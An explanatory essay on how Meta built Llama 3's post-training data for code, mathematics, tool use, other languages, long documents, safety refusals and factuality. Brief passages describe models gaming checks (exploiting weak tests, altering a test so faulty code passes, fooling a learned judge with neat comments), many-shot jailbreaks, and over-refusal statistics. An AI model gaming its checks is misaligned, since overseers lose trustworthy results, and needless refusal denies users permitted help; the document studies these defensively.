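Llama 3 wrote worse code in less common languages such as TypeScript and PHP than in Python or C++, because its training data contained less code in those languages. To get more, Meta had the model translate existing programs from the common languages into the less common ones, then checked the results by parsing, compiling and running them. Meta reports a significant improvement on MultiPL-E, a benchmark that covers many programming languages.

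Translated code can be tested more strictly, because running the original program gives the correct outputs. For example, a translated program that counts meetings should return the same number as the original for any list of meetings. Meta says it ran the translations but doesn't say whether it compared their outputs with the originals'.

Running the code is less useful for judging explanations and documentation, so Meta used backtranslation for these. It produced about 1.2 million dialogues on explaining, generating, documenting and debugging code. For example, Llama 3 might write documentation for an existing program that counts meetings, then try to recreate the program from the documentation alone. If the documentation leaves out the rule about meetings that end at ten, the new program may count them wrongly. Llama 3 compares the new program with the original and scores the match, and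 Meta keeps the examples with the highest scores.

Recreating a program from its documentation tests whether the documentation contains enough information, but not whether it is pleasant or quick to read. Documentation that restates every line of code would make the program easy to recreate, but few programmers would want it. Llama 3 also judges the recreated program against the original, and it may miss differences that running both would reveal.

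Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples. About 1 million came from execution feedback and 1.2 million from backtranslation. That leaves roughly half a million from translation between programming languages, if the three groups don't overlap.

### The filter that removed the hard prompts

Meta needed a different check for the responses it selected by rejection sampling, because they may contain no code that can be run. Many mix code with ordinary text, and some prompts ask for pseudocode or a small change to a longer program. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each response one point for correct code and one for good style, and at first kept only responses with both points.

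Benchmark scores fell, and Meta found that the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. For example, if 80 of 100 prompts are easy and 20 are hard, and 90% of the easy responses pass but only 30% of the hard ones do, the filter keeps 72 easy examples and 6 hard ones. The share of hard prompts falls from 20% to about 8%. The remaining responses are better on average, but they include few examples of the problems on which the next model most needs training.

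Meta fixed this by revising some responses to the hardest prompts until they earned both points. It reports that the resulting balance of quality and difficulty gave the best performance, but again gives no scores.

Mathematics experiments by Toshniwal and colleagues suggest why losing prompts can hurt more than keeping some bad responses. With the dataset fixed at 256,000 examples, increasing the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500 raised accuracy by 10.5 points. In datasets of at least 256,000 examples, having up to 20% incorrect solutions did little or no harm.

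Revising a response until a model judge approves it carries a risk. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) argues that a learned judge relies on surface features, and that a model optimised against the judge will find any feature that is easy to change without improving the program. For instance, neat comments could earn the style point and might also make a faulty program look correct. Running the code, where possible, would catch some of these cases.

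### Finding problems and checking solutions in mathematics

Meta found fewer good problems as the mathematics got harder, so it turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers. It also classified mathematical skills, identified those where Llama 3 was weak, and asked people to write problems for them.

For each problem, Llama 3 wrote several step-by-step solutions, and Meta kept those with the correct final answer. This check is easy to run but can miss bad reasoning. To simplify 16/64, for example, a model might cross out the two sixes and get 1/4. The answer is correct, but the same method would wrongly turn 16/65 into 1/5.

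Meta used Llama 3 to judge whether solutions were valid, and trained two kinds of reward model to filter out bad reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a stepwise one scores each step and could reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Some solutions combined text with Python code, which Meta ran to eliminate those with invalid reasoning.

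For the most difficult problems, Meta used the stepwise reward models to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution one step at a time, trying several continuations and exploring the promising ones further. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model would need 1,024 attempts on average to write a complete solution without an error. If a perfect reward model checked each step before the next was written, the search would need only about 20 steps. Real reward models make mistakes, so the reduction is smaller, but it grows quickly with the length of the solution.

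Meta also prompted Llama 3 to correct failed solutions, so the data included examples of recovering from an error as well as solutions without errors.

It's unclear how much the more elaborate filters helped. Toshniwal and colleagues used either Llama 3.1 405B or Nvidia's 340B reward model to identify and remove solutions that reached the correct answer by apparently faulty reasoning. The four filters removed 6% to 12% of 128,000 solutions. Accuracy was 43.6% without any filter and between 43.0% and 43.8% with one. In a manual check of 20 solutions that the filters had flagged, about 60% were wrong.

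These solutions came from a strong teacher that could solve most of the problems, and they were used to train an 8B student. Meta was trying to improve the teacher itself, often on harder problems, so careful filtering may have mattered more. Toshniwal and colleagues also suspect that faulty reasoning behind correct answers made the 8B model's own solutions worse training data than the 405B model's. If so, the 8B model's solutions must have contained more faulty reasoning than SFT can tolerate.

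OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset from NVIDIA, shows that Meta's 8B model could have learned more mathematics from the 405B model. NVIDIA used the 405B model to write solutions to about 600,000 questions, most of them new. The new questions had no known answers, so NVIDIA sampled 32 solutions to each and treated the most common answer as correct. SFT on the resulting 14 million examples brought the 8B base model to 67.8% on MATH, compared with 51.9% for Meta's 8B Instruct model. For the 70B model, the gain over Meta's Instruct version was only 3.9 points. Some gain was expected at both sizes, because NVIDIA trained its models only on mathematics and Meta's were general assistants.

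Llama's solutions were 40% longer than those in the format Toshniwal and colleagues designed, and an 8B model scored 3.9 points higher when trained on the shorter format.

### Automatic checks compared with human preference

A preference only ranks one response above another, so an annotator can prefer a program that doesn't work to one that is even worse. A program passes or fails a test regardless of how other programs do, and the result means the same thing for every prompt, unlike the reward model's scores. A computer can easily test millions of programs.

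| Signal | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and linter | Cheap, and needs no tests | Accepts valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Generated unit tests | Check what the program does | The test is weak, or wrong in the same way as the program |
| Known final answer | Reliable and hard to argue with | Bad reasoning reaches the correct answer |
| Stepwise reward model | Can locate the faulty step | Misjudges unfamiliar reasoning |
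| Llama 3 as judge | Works on text and partial code | Rewards appearance or rejects hard cases |
| Human preference | Covers clarity, tone and usefulness | Misses bugs and depends on the annotator's skill |

An answer can also pass automatic checks without being what the user wanted. A program that counts meetings might pass every test but be too badly written to maintain. Meta kept collecting human comparisons for code and reasoning, and used system prompts and model judges to improve style.

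### Later evidence on verified answers

Since Llama 3, developers have increasingly used these checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives an objective with the same KL penalty as ordinary RLHF, but the reward is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails.

Fine-tuning on filtered solutions is closely related. For a single prompt, the direction that most increases the chance of passing is:

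∇ P(pass) = P(pass) × average of ∇ log π(y) over responses that pass

An SFT step on the current model's passing responses therefore moves the weights in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step without the penalty. Meta's samples, however, came from an earlier model.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model directly on its failures. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each response's reward with the average for its group, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. GRPO then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. The model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves. The same paper finds that training a model only to judge its own answers also makes it better at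 producing them. Meta describes using Llama 3's self-verification only to filter data.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents verified rewards as an improvement on human feedback for reasoning tasks, with DeepSeek's models as its main example. DeepSeek started from a base model and used reinforcement learning to strengthen effective patterns of reasoning, which reduced the need for supervised examples. Llama 3 instead learned to reason mainly by imitating solutions that Meta had selected.

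How far a model can exploit these rewards depends on how its output is checked. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes exact checks in mathematics and code as reliable and not directly open to manipulation, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a program can exploit weak tests without being correct. That warning clearly applies to Meta's generated tests.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* offers the most direct evidence on a loop like Meta's, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own accepted programs. With a strict check, improvements accumulated across rounds, and the model scored higher on all 25 held-out tasks than one trained by ordinary SFT. As the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 25% to 100%, the gain rose roughly in proportion. If the same holds for Llama 3, every faulty program that passed because the model had changed a test reduced what the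 next round could gain.

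## Data for tool use, other languages and long documents

A computer can check a program by running it, but it has no such test for whether a web search was worth making, a reply in Hindi sounds natural or a summary covers a whole book. Meta adapted its common loop to each of these skills:

| Step | Tool use | Other languages | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | One message at a time | At first with a multilingual expert | Short conversations only |
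| Rejection sampling | None, because it brought no gain | After a check of the response's language | Not mentioned |
| Main sources of SFT data | Synthetic conversations, then human annotation | Existing language datasets and translated mathematics | Synthetic examples from earlier models |

### A conversation with two tool calls

Llama 3 has three built-in tools: Brave Search for recent events and specific facts, a Python interpreter for calculations and uploaded files, and Wolfram Alpha for mathematics and science. Meta also trained the model for zero-shot tool use, which means calling functions it has never seen, using only a description in the prompt. The model writes each call as text, and other software runs it and adds the result to the conversation.

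Suppose a user asks when Iceland's population will reach 500,000 if it keeps growing at last year's rate. The system prompt turns on search and the interpreter. It also gives today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff, in the format shown in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The two dates are a clue that the model's knowledge may not include last year's figures.

The model writes a short plan and a search query. In this invented example, the search returns a population of 390,000 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The model then writes a line of Python that divides log(500,000/390,000) by log(1.02), and the interpreter returns about 12.5. The model's final answer is that the population will reach 500,000 in about twelve and a half years.

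The model wrote three messages in response to the user's one question, and it had to end each of them correctly. According to Meta, a call to a built-in tool ends with an end-of-message marker, while a call to a user-defined function ends with an end-of-turn marker. Meta left such markers out of the DPO loss, so the model presumably learned the difference mainly from SFT.

### Judging one message at a time

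For tool use, annotators compared two versions of the next message instead of two complete responses. If both had major problems, they edited one. The chosen or edited message then joined the conversation, and they moved on to the next message. Annotators could not rank or edit what the tools returned.

Judging each message gives more precise feedback than judging whole conversations. If the model gets each of three messages right 80% of the time, only 51% of its conversations contain no mistake, and in 24% of pairs both conversations contain at least one. A single verdict on such a pair wouldn't show whether the search, the calculation or the final answer went wrong. Three separate verdicts would, and a bad search doesn't affect the comparison of later messages.

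Meta did no rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. It doesn't explain the lack of gains. One possible reason is that there are few ways to write a good tool call, so 30 samples may contain many copies of the same search query. Another is that the reward model has to score a query before the search results are known. The benchmarks may also have mostly checked the calls, in which case better final answers would not have raised the scores.

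### Synthetic data first, human data second

Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic conversations from earlier Llama 3 checkpoints to teach it basic tool use, so annotators had less to correct. As the model improved, Meta gave annotators harder tasks, moving from single exchanges with a tool to longer dialogues and then to multi-step tasks and data analysis.

For the simplest synthetic data, Llama 3 wrote questions that needed a tool, such as ones about events after its training data ended. It then wrote the call, Meta's software ran it, and the model answered using the result. Meta removed about 30% of these examples because the call couldn't run or the format was wrong. This filter can't replace an annotator who reads the messages, because it misses calls that run but are wrong, such as a search for Ireland's population instead of Iceland's.

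For harder examples, Llama 3 wrote tasks that required at least two tool calls, then solved them by alternating between reasoning and calling tools. Meta also collected prompts about uploaded files in 12 formats, including PDFs, spreadsheets and Python files. The tasks were to summarise a file, fix or speed up code, or analyse and plot data. Later human annotations included tasks with more than three steps and cases where a tool returned no satisfactory result.

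For zero-shot tool use, Meta started with function calls and then generated questions to match them. It took real calls from the Stack, a large public collection of source code, removed functions that lacked documentation or didn't run, and had Llama 3 write a question for each remaining call. For a call that converts 50 euros to yen, the question might be "How much is 50 euros in yen?" Because the correct call was already known, no annotator had to supply it. Meta also included calls that use another call's result and questions that need several independent calls. For longer dialogues, several copies of Llama 3 with different instructions generated the subject, the functions, the user's requests, the calls and the responses.

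This method probably produces few examples of incomplete requests, because a question written to match a finished call will usually contain everything the call needs. Real users leave things out. If someone asks "How much is 50 in yen?", the model should ask which currency they mean.

### Learning when not to call a tool

If every training question needs a tool, the model may learn to use one for everything. Meta therefore added easy mathematics and general-knowledge questions answered without tools, even though the system prompt had enabled them. It also varied the system prompts to teach the model to use only enabled tools.

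Later work supports this precaution. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that tools help most when the model needs them. When it doesn't, they often add nothing and can do harm. In tests graded by a language model, retrieval lowered the scores of 11.4% of the responses that had earned full marks for completeness without a tool, and 8.5% of those that had earned full marks for relevance. The rest kept their full marks, so most unnecessary calls wasted time without lowering these scores.

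*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when the only tools offered didn't fit the request, leading models correctly avoided a call 80.2% of the time on average, and error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) suggests that a model may call the wrong tool because the details in a request fit the tool's input fields. Suppose the only available function books flights and takes two cities and a date. If a user asks how long the train from Paris to Rome takes on 3 May, the request contains all three inputs, so the model may try to book a flight. Many tests rarely trigger this mistake because they pair requests with random tools, whose fields seldom fit.

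Meta's easy questions don't cover this case, because the model could answer them without any tool. Meta describes the zero-shot data as requests paired with matching calls and doesn't mention examples where none of the functions fits. The data may have included some, but if not, the model had to learn from other data not to make a call when no function fits.

Meta's message-by-message human comparisons could have helped Llama 3 learn when to call a tool. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, tested whether models knew when to call a tool, when to ask the user for more information and when to admit that the available tools couldn't answer the question. Preference training improved these decisions considerably more than SFT did. A preference pair can contrast a premature call with a sensible question, whereas SFT shows only the right choice. For Meta's comparisons to teach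 this, the annotators would have needed to see both options often.

### Where the multilingual data came from

Meta worked on seven languages besides English: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Only about 8% of the tokens in its main pre-training mix were multilingual, so annotators at first worked with responses from a multilingual expert, a model trained further on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens.

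The SFT data came from four sources. The last column multiplies each share by the 3.01% of SFT examples that were multilingual, assuming that Meta counted examples in both cases:

| Source | Share of multilingual SFT data | Share of all SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations by linguists and native speakers | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| Data from other language tasks | 44.2% | 1.33% |
| Rejection sampling | 18.8% | 0.57% |
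| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% | 1.04% |

The human annotations were mostly open-ended prompts like those real users write. They made up only about 7 in every 10,000 SFT examples, but rejection sampling reused human-written prompts, which increased the annotations' influence.

To make the largest group, Meta rewrote existing datasets, such as collections of exam questions, as dialogues. It also took pairs of matching sentences from texts that exist in two languages and placed them in templates that resembled conversations about translation or language learning. It removed poor examples using automatic language detection and a tool for judging translations.

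### Keeping responses in the right language

For multilingual rejection sampling, Meta chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in the early rounds. High temperatures made some responses more creative but also led the model to switch languages unnaturally, so Meta set the temperature to 0.6 for the last round.

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a Thai sentence can continue with either a Thai word, with probability 98%, or an English word, with probability 2%. At temperature 0.6, the English word's probability falls to 0.15%. If a response had ten such points, the chance of at least one switch to English would be 18% at temperature 1 and 1.5% at temperature 0.6.

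Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured this effect in Command R, a model from their company, Cohere. Among responses in six languages with non-Latin scripts, excluding those with whole lines in the wrong language, 96.4% contained no stray English words at a temperature of 0.5, 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. Meta's choice of 0.6 is just before the steep part of the decline, although the exact numbers will differ between models. In a small sample of Chinese responses, the model tended to switch languages where several next tokens had similar probabilities.

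Before the reward model chose among the responses, Meta also checked that each one matched the language and script of the prompt. If a user writes Hindi in Latin letters, for example, the response shouldn't be in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The order matters because the reward model had learned mostly from English comparisons and might have given its highest score to a good answer in the wrong language.

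### Why Meta translated only mathematics

Meta mostly avoided translating English data into other languages, though this would have been an easy way to get more data. Machine-translated text often sounds unnatural, and it can carry over biases about names, gender and culture. The tasks would also still be ones that English speakers ask for. For example, few people in Thailand would ask for help with a Thanksgiving menu, however well the request was translated.

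Meta generally avoided translated training data but made an exception for its synthetic mathematics problems because their language is simple. It found few or no quality issues in the translations and reports strong gains on MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics in several languages.

However, MGSM is a lenient test of translated data, because its problems are translated from English and it scores only the final number. A model could write stilted Thai and still get full marks. Meta's result therefore supports translating mathematics data but is little evidence for translating other kinds. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares translated and native instruction data in eight models and concludes that the choice of benchmark is crucial when judging the difference. It suggests a lower learning rate or training on several languages at once if translated data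 can't be avoided.

### An outside test of the multilingual models

Marchisio and colleagues also tested the 70B Instruct models from April and July 2024. A response passed if every line was in the language the user wanted.

| Test | Llama 3 70B, April | Llama 3.1 70B, July |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response in the same language, average of 15 languages | 46.0% | 99.0% |
| German | 31.0% | 100% |
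| Korean | 0% | 100% |
| English prompt asking for a response in another language | 30.3% | 81.4% |

The April Instruct model often answered non-English prompts in English, which is less surprising given that Meta intended it for use in English. The problem came from post-training rather than pre-training. On six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the April base model responded in the right language 94.7% of the time and the Instruct model only 12.1%. Better post-training could therefore plausibly fix it.

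The model also improved in languages outside Meta's list of seven. Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese all had pass rates of 100%, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of answering in the user's language. The test didn't measure the quality of the answers, and it didn't include Thai.

An experiment by Marchisio and colleagues helps explain how a small amount of data could have such a large effect. Fine-tuning the Command R base model on English data alone lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning it on a mix of 90% English and 10% multilingual data raised the rate to 98.3%. Only 3% of Meta's examples were multilingual, but its dataset was much larger than those of most research groups.

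The same experiment suggests why English instructions to write in another language remained harder. On these prompts, multilingual SFT scored 78.2% and English SFT scored 78.3%. Preference training raised the score to 85.7% with English data alone and to 89.4% with a half-multilingual mix. These prompts test how well a model follows an English instruction as much as how well it knows the other language. Llama 3.1 did worst when asked for Korean (51.5%) or Japanese (59.4%).

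Models also make mistakes when prompts mix languages. *OLA* (2026) describes models whose answers to Korean-English questions contain stray words in Chinese or Cyrillic script, as well as Korean that reads like a word-for-word translation.

### Making long examples with a short-context model

Near the end of pre-training, Meta extended Llama 3's context window from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. When Meta then applied its existing SFT recipe, which used only short examples, the model lost much of its new ability with long documents. Meta needed long examples, but asking people to read tens of thousands of tokens for each one was largely impractical, so it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write most of them.

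For question answering, Meta split long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version of Llama 3 write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. In training, the new model received the complete document, so it had to find the relevant passage itself. But the earlier version was given only one chunk for each question, and a document of 128,000 tokens has 16, so some answers may be wrong for the document as a whole. For example, a question might ask where a novel's heroine lives when she moves house in a later chunk.

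For summarisation data, Meta similarly had a model summarise each chunk and then summarise the summaries. The new model learned to produce the final summary from the full text. Meta also wrote questions about the summaries that required understanding the whole document, which partly offsets the narrow scope of the chunk-based questions. But a connection between two distant passages can still be lost if the summary of either chunk leaves it out.

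The third task used code. Meta looked at which Python files in a repository imported which others and chose files that at least five others depended on. It removed one of these and asked the model to identify the files that needed it and write the missing code, so the original repository contained the right answer.

Meta sorted all these examples into groups of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens so that it could target particular lengths.

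### How much is 0.1%?

Meta tested different amounts and found that adding 0.1% of long synthetic data gave the best results across short and long benchmarks. That sounds tiny, but the final SFT mix shows how much depends on the unit. Long examples made up 0.11% of the total, at an average of 38,135.6 tokens each, while the average for all examples was 846.1:

share of tokens = 0.0011 × 38,135.6 / 846.1 ≈ 5%

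If we count only the final responses, which average 740.5 tokens in the long examples and 310.4 overall, long examples provide about 0.26% of the tokens the model learns to produce. The long documents take up a noticeable part of the computation, but most of their text is only input.

*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier Meta paper that extended Llama 2's context window, found that fine-tuning on short instructions alone already produced a decent long-context model. Adding synthetic long examples worked better when the model was also trained to predict the long input itself, which significantly improved results on most tasks. Llama 3's SFT loss excludes the prompt, so Meta seems to have dropped this technique.

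### Do models need long examples at all?

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, reached a different conclusion with a close relative of Meta's model. They extended the April Llama 3 8B Instruct model to 512,000 tokens, then fine-tuned it on ordinary short conversations mixed with different amounts of synthetic long data:

| Long data, share of tokens | Average long-context score | Looking up stored values | Questions about books |
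|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 65.7 | 49.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 61.5 | 45.3 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 62.0 | 44.8 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 45.8 | 42.3 |

The model did best on average with no long examples. Another set of long data, written by a stronger model, Llama 3 70B, didn't help either. The percentages in the table are shares of tokens, but Meta's 0.1% is not, so Meta's mix belongs between the rows for 3% and 10%, where the scores are about two points below the best.

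Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. The first is that other teams may have done too little long-context pre-training, and long SFT examples made up for it. This doesn't fit Llama 3.1 well, because Meta used 800 billion tokens for that stage and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion. The second is that Meta had far more short SFT data, which would weaken the model's long-context ability unless some long examples were mixed in.

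The dataset sizes support this second idea. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on a billion tokens, equal to about 1.2 million examples of Meta's average length. Meta generated more than twice that many synthetic examples for code alone. Meta also reports that the model lost an ability it already had, which sounds more like forgetting than insufficient pre-training.

Other results are mixed. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) used only SFT examples shorter than 8,000 tokens and also got strong long-context results. But Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, found that synthetic long data clearly helped their 3-billion-parameter model, even though their SFT set was also a billion tokens. Long examples made up 60% of that set. So the size of the SFT set can't be the whole explanation, and the quality of the synthetic data or the model's earlier training probably matters too.

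Long examples may also affect short tasks, so Meta tested both. In *Instella*, the complete long-context training lowered the score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, from 71.4 to 68.8. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied SFT separately, starting from Gao and colleagues' base model. Models fine-tuned on three long datasets averaged 57.8 to 58.3 on short tasks, while those fine-tuned on two short datasets averaged 53.4 and 57.5. The gap between the two short datasets' scores is larger than the gap between the better one and the long datasets' scores, so the content of the data may matter more than its length.

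Zheng and colleagues also found that training on long examples made models rely too heavily on the text in their context, while training on short ones made them rely too heavily on what they had memorised. Mixing the two reduced both biases, which is another reason to include some long examples, though it doesn't establish what percentage to use.

### Why DPO could stay short

Meta kept using only short-context data for DPO. This did not harm long-context performance as long as the SFT model was already good at long-context tasks. Meta suspects this is because DPO takes fewer training steps than SFT, and so has less opportunity to damage the model's abilities.

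SFT also has to turn a text predictor into an assistant, which may require larger changes, while DPO adjusts a model that already works as one. The DPO loss also compares the model with the reference model on each response, but only for the short conversations in the data.

*Instella* provides some independent support, since DPO improved its results on long tasks even though the DPO examples had at most 2,000 tokens. However, its DPO learning rate was one-twentieth of Meta's, so its weights probably changed less. Gao and colleagues left preference training for future work. The practical benefit for Meta was large because annotators never had to compare two responses to a book-length document.

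## Safety and factuality data that teach the model when to refuse

Meta trained Llama 3 to decline requests when the response could do harm or when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. It did this by adding refusals to the training data in the same loop used to train the model's other skills. This training may also make the model refuse requests it should answer.

### Two error rates

Meta tracked the *violation rate*, which is how often the model's responses break a safety policy, and the *false refusal rate*, which is how often it refuses harmless prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts a refusal as false if a plausible, safe response was possible. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that uses the same definition, gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

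Either rate can mislead on its own. Take three invented models, each tested on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

| Model | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses any prompt with a violent or criminal word | 10% | 85% |
| Considers the whole request | 12% | 8% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |

Most people would choose the second model, although the first has the lowest violation rate and the third has the lowest false refusal rate. Given 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, the first model would give two fewer harmful responses than the second but wrongly refuse 770 more harmless prompts.

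### Adversarial and borderline prompts

Meta collected two kinds of safety prompt. Adversarial prompts are designed to elicit a harmful response, either through a direct request or through a jailbreak, which disguises the request to get around safety training. Borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, look similar but should get a helpful answer. A model trained only on adversarial prompts might learn to refuse any prompt containing the word "steal".

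Most of the safety data came from people working for Meta's data vendors. Meta found that the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. It also found that the vendors' data could contain errors, particularly where a policy was subtle, so it built AI tools to help check the data. Meta also used models to write more adversarial prompts, for example by altering existing ones to fit new kinds of attack. For refusals, it wrote a guideline on tone, rewrote older examples to match it and trained a classifier to check the result.

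Safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, so Meta collected data for each one. Long context windows also let an attacker fill the prompt with made-up exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Meta added SFT examples in which the model behaves safely despite such exchanges. Meta says this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 exchanges and had little or no effect on false refusals.

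### Balancing the SFT mix

Meta combined the safety data with the helpfulness data for SFT and had to balance the two. It also had to balance adversarial examples against borderline ones, and it used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. The breakdown of SFT data by topic covers only the helpfulness data, so the share of safety data is unknown.

Meta compared several training data mixes and found that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to be about as safe. The smaller model also had a worse trade-off between violations and false refusals. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If a small model relies more on individual words, it will need more examples to learn the exceptions, leaving less of the mix for other data. The final balance may not match any single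 mix, because Meta also averaged models trained on different data.

Borderline data seem to work outside Meta too. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 15,000 training examples built from harmless prompts that sound toxic. Fine-tuning on these substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making the models less safe overall. The responses in these examples explicitly separate the safe reading of a prompt from the unsafe one, but Meta doesn't say that its own responses do this.

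### Response pairs for safety DPO

Meta also added adversarial and borderline prompts to its DPO data, in proportions that depended on the model's size. It found DPO particularly effective when the two responses to a prompt were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their vectors had a cosine similarity close to zero.

If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, a polite refusal and a preachy one would probably have similar vectors, while a refusal and a set of instructions should be further apart. If the user instead asks how to get into their own house without waking the baby, the instructions become the chosen response and the refusal the rejected one. To get both pairs right, the model has to take the request into account, because neither kind of response is always the chosen one.

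Razin and colleagues ran experiments in which DPO made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse less often, and their results support Meta's finding. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful responses tended to score as more similar than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of harmful responses.

The similarity score also suggests why orthogonal pairs would help. For an orthogonal pair, the inner product in the score is zero and only the subtracted term remains, so the score falls in the low range where chosen responses became more likely. Such pairs seem to be rare in ordinary data. For Llama 3 8B on one common preference dataset, more than 99% of the inner products were positive, so Meta probably had to construct its pairs.

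However, the choice of embedding matters. When Razin and colleagues used only the last vector of each response instead of the sum, the inner product did not predict which pairs would cause trouble. Meta doesn't say which embedding it used or give results for other kinds of pairs, so its advice is hard to follow exactly.

### Meta's safety results and outside tests

Meta measured safety on internal benchmarks with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. It acknowledges that nobody outside the company can reproduce the results, so it doesn't name the three competitors in its charts. It also doesn't give the proportions of the data mixes.

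According to Meta, the 405B model on its own had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model but a higher false refusal rate. Meta also tested it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B classifier that checks prompts and responses for harmful content, and reports that the combination was at least as safe as two commercial systems in every supported language.

The filter makes false refusals more common. In English, checking both prompts and responses reduced violations by 86% but increased false refusals by 102%. Checking only responses reduced violations by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. These changes are relative, so checking only responses would raise a 10% false refusal rate to 12.5%.

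The AILuminate benchmark provides an outside check on violations. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium whose list of hazards inspired Meta's risk categories. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Llama 3.1 405B and a compressed version of the 8B model "Good", the same as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Gemma 2 9B earned "Very Good".

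MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a "Good" system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference based on the best open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A "Very Good" system gives less than half as many. The 405B model was therefore competitive, as Meta claims, but not among the safest. The two Llama models got the same grade, but one could still give nearly three times as many violating responses as the other. The test also uses only single messages, whereas Meta's red team, which attacks the model to find weaknesses, got more harmful responses from longer conversations.

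These grades count only violations, so a system could earn the top one by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the harmless prompts in *FalseReject*. Those prompts are unusually hard, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the ones that at least one model had refused. The same models refused an average of 40% of the *FalseReject* prompts but only 6% of those in *OR-Bench*. Meta's claim of a low false refusal rate is therefore hard to judge without seeing its borderline prompts.

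Some outside evidence suggests that Meta reduced false refusals over time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models told to adopt the persona of someone from a particular social group. False refusals fell substantially from the earlier to the later Llama series, though the comparison doesn't show which change in training caused the drop. Gemma 2 9B, which had a better AILuminate grade, wrongly refused 13% of the prompts that asked it to judge offensiveness.

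### Finding out what the model doesn't know

For factual questions, Meta followed the principle that post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from Gekhman and colleagues that adding new facts through fine-tuning can encourage a model to hallucinate, or make things up. A model trained on responses that repeatedly state facts it doesn't know may learn to sound certain whether or not it knows the answer.

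Meta needed to find questions that Llama 3 couldn't answer, so it used a six-step procedure, shown here with an invented lighthouse:

1. Meta takes a snippet from the pre-training data, which says that the lighthouse opened in 1873.
2. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the snippet: "When did the lighthouse open?"
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times, presumably without seeing the snippet.
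4. Llama 3 acts as a judge and checks each answer against the snippet.
5. It also scores how informative each answer is. "A long time ago" may be correct but isn't much use.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, such as "I don't know when it opened". Meta uses the refusal as training data.

If "consistently" means that every answer is wrong, generating more answers per question would produce fewer refusals. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would get all five answers wrong 33% of the time, but all ten wrong only 11% of the time. Meta doesn't say how many answers it used.

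### When the model is consistently wrong

Suppose Llama 3 mixes up two digits and answers "1837" every time. A check based on agreement between answers, like the majority vote NVIDIA used for mathematics, would accept the wrong answer. Meta's procedure catches the error because it compares the answers with the snippet, and Meta then trains Llama 3 to say that it doesn't know.

Training the model to refuse one question may not teach it when to refuse others. If it gives a different year each time it is asked for a date, its token probabilities reflect its uncertainty, and it can learn to refuse whenever they follow that pattern. If it always gives the same wrong year, such as 1837, the probabilities may look the same as for a correct answer. Training can still teach it to refuse that question, but does little to help it recognise other confident mistakes and could even teach it to refuse questions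 it would answer correctly.

The snippet can also be wrong. If it gives 1837 and the model correctly answers 1873 every time, Meta's procedure teaches the model to refuse. Because pre-training data are sometimes contradictory or incorrect, Meta added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where such errors and contradictions are common.

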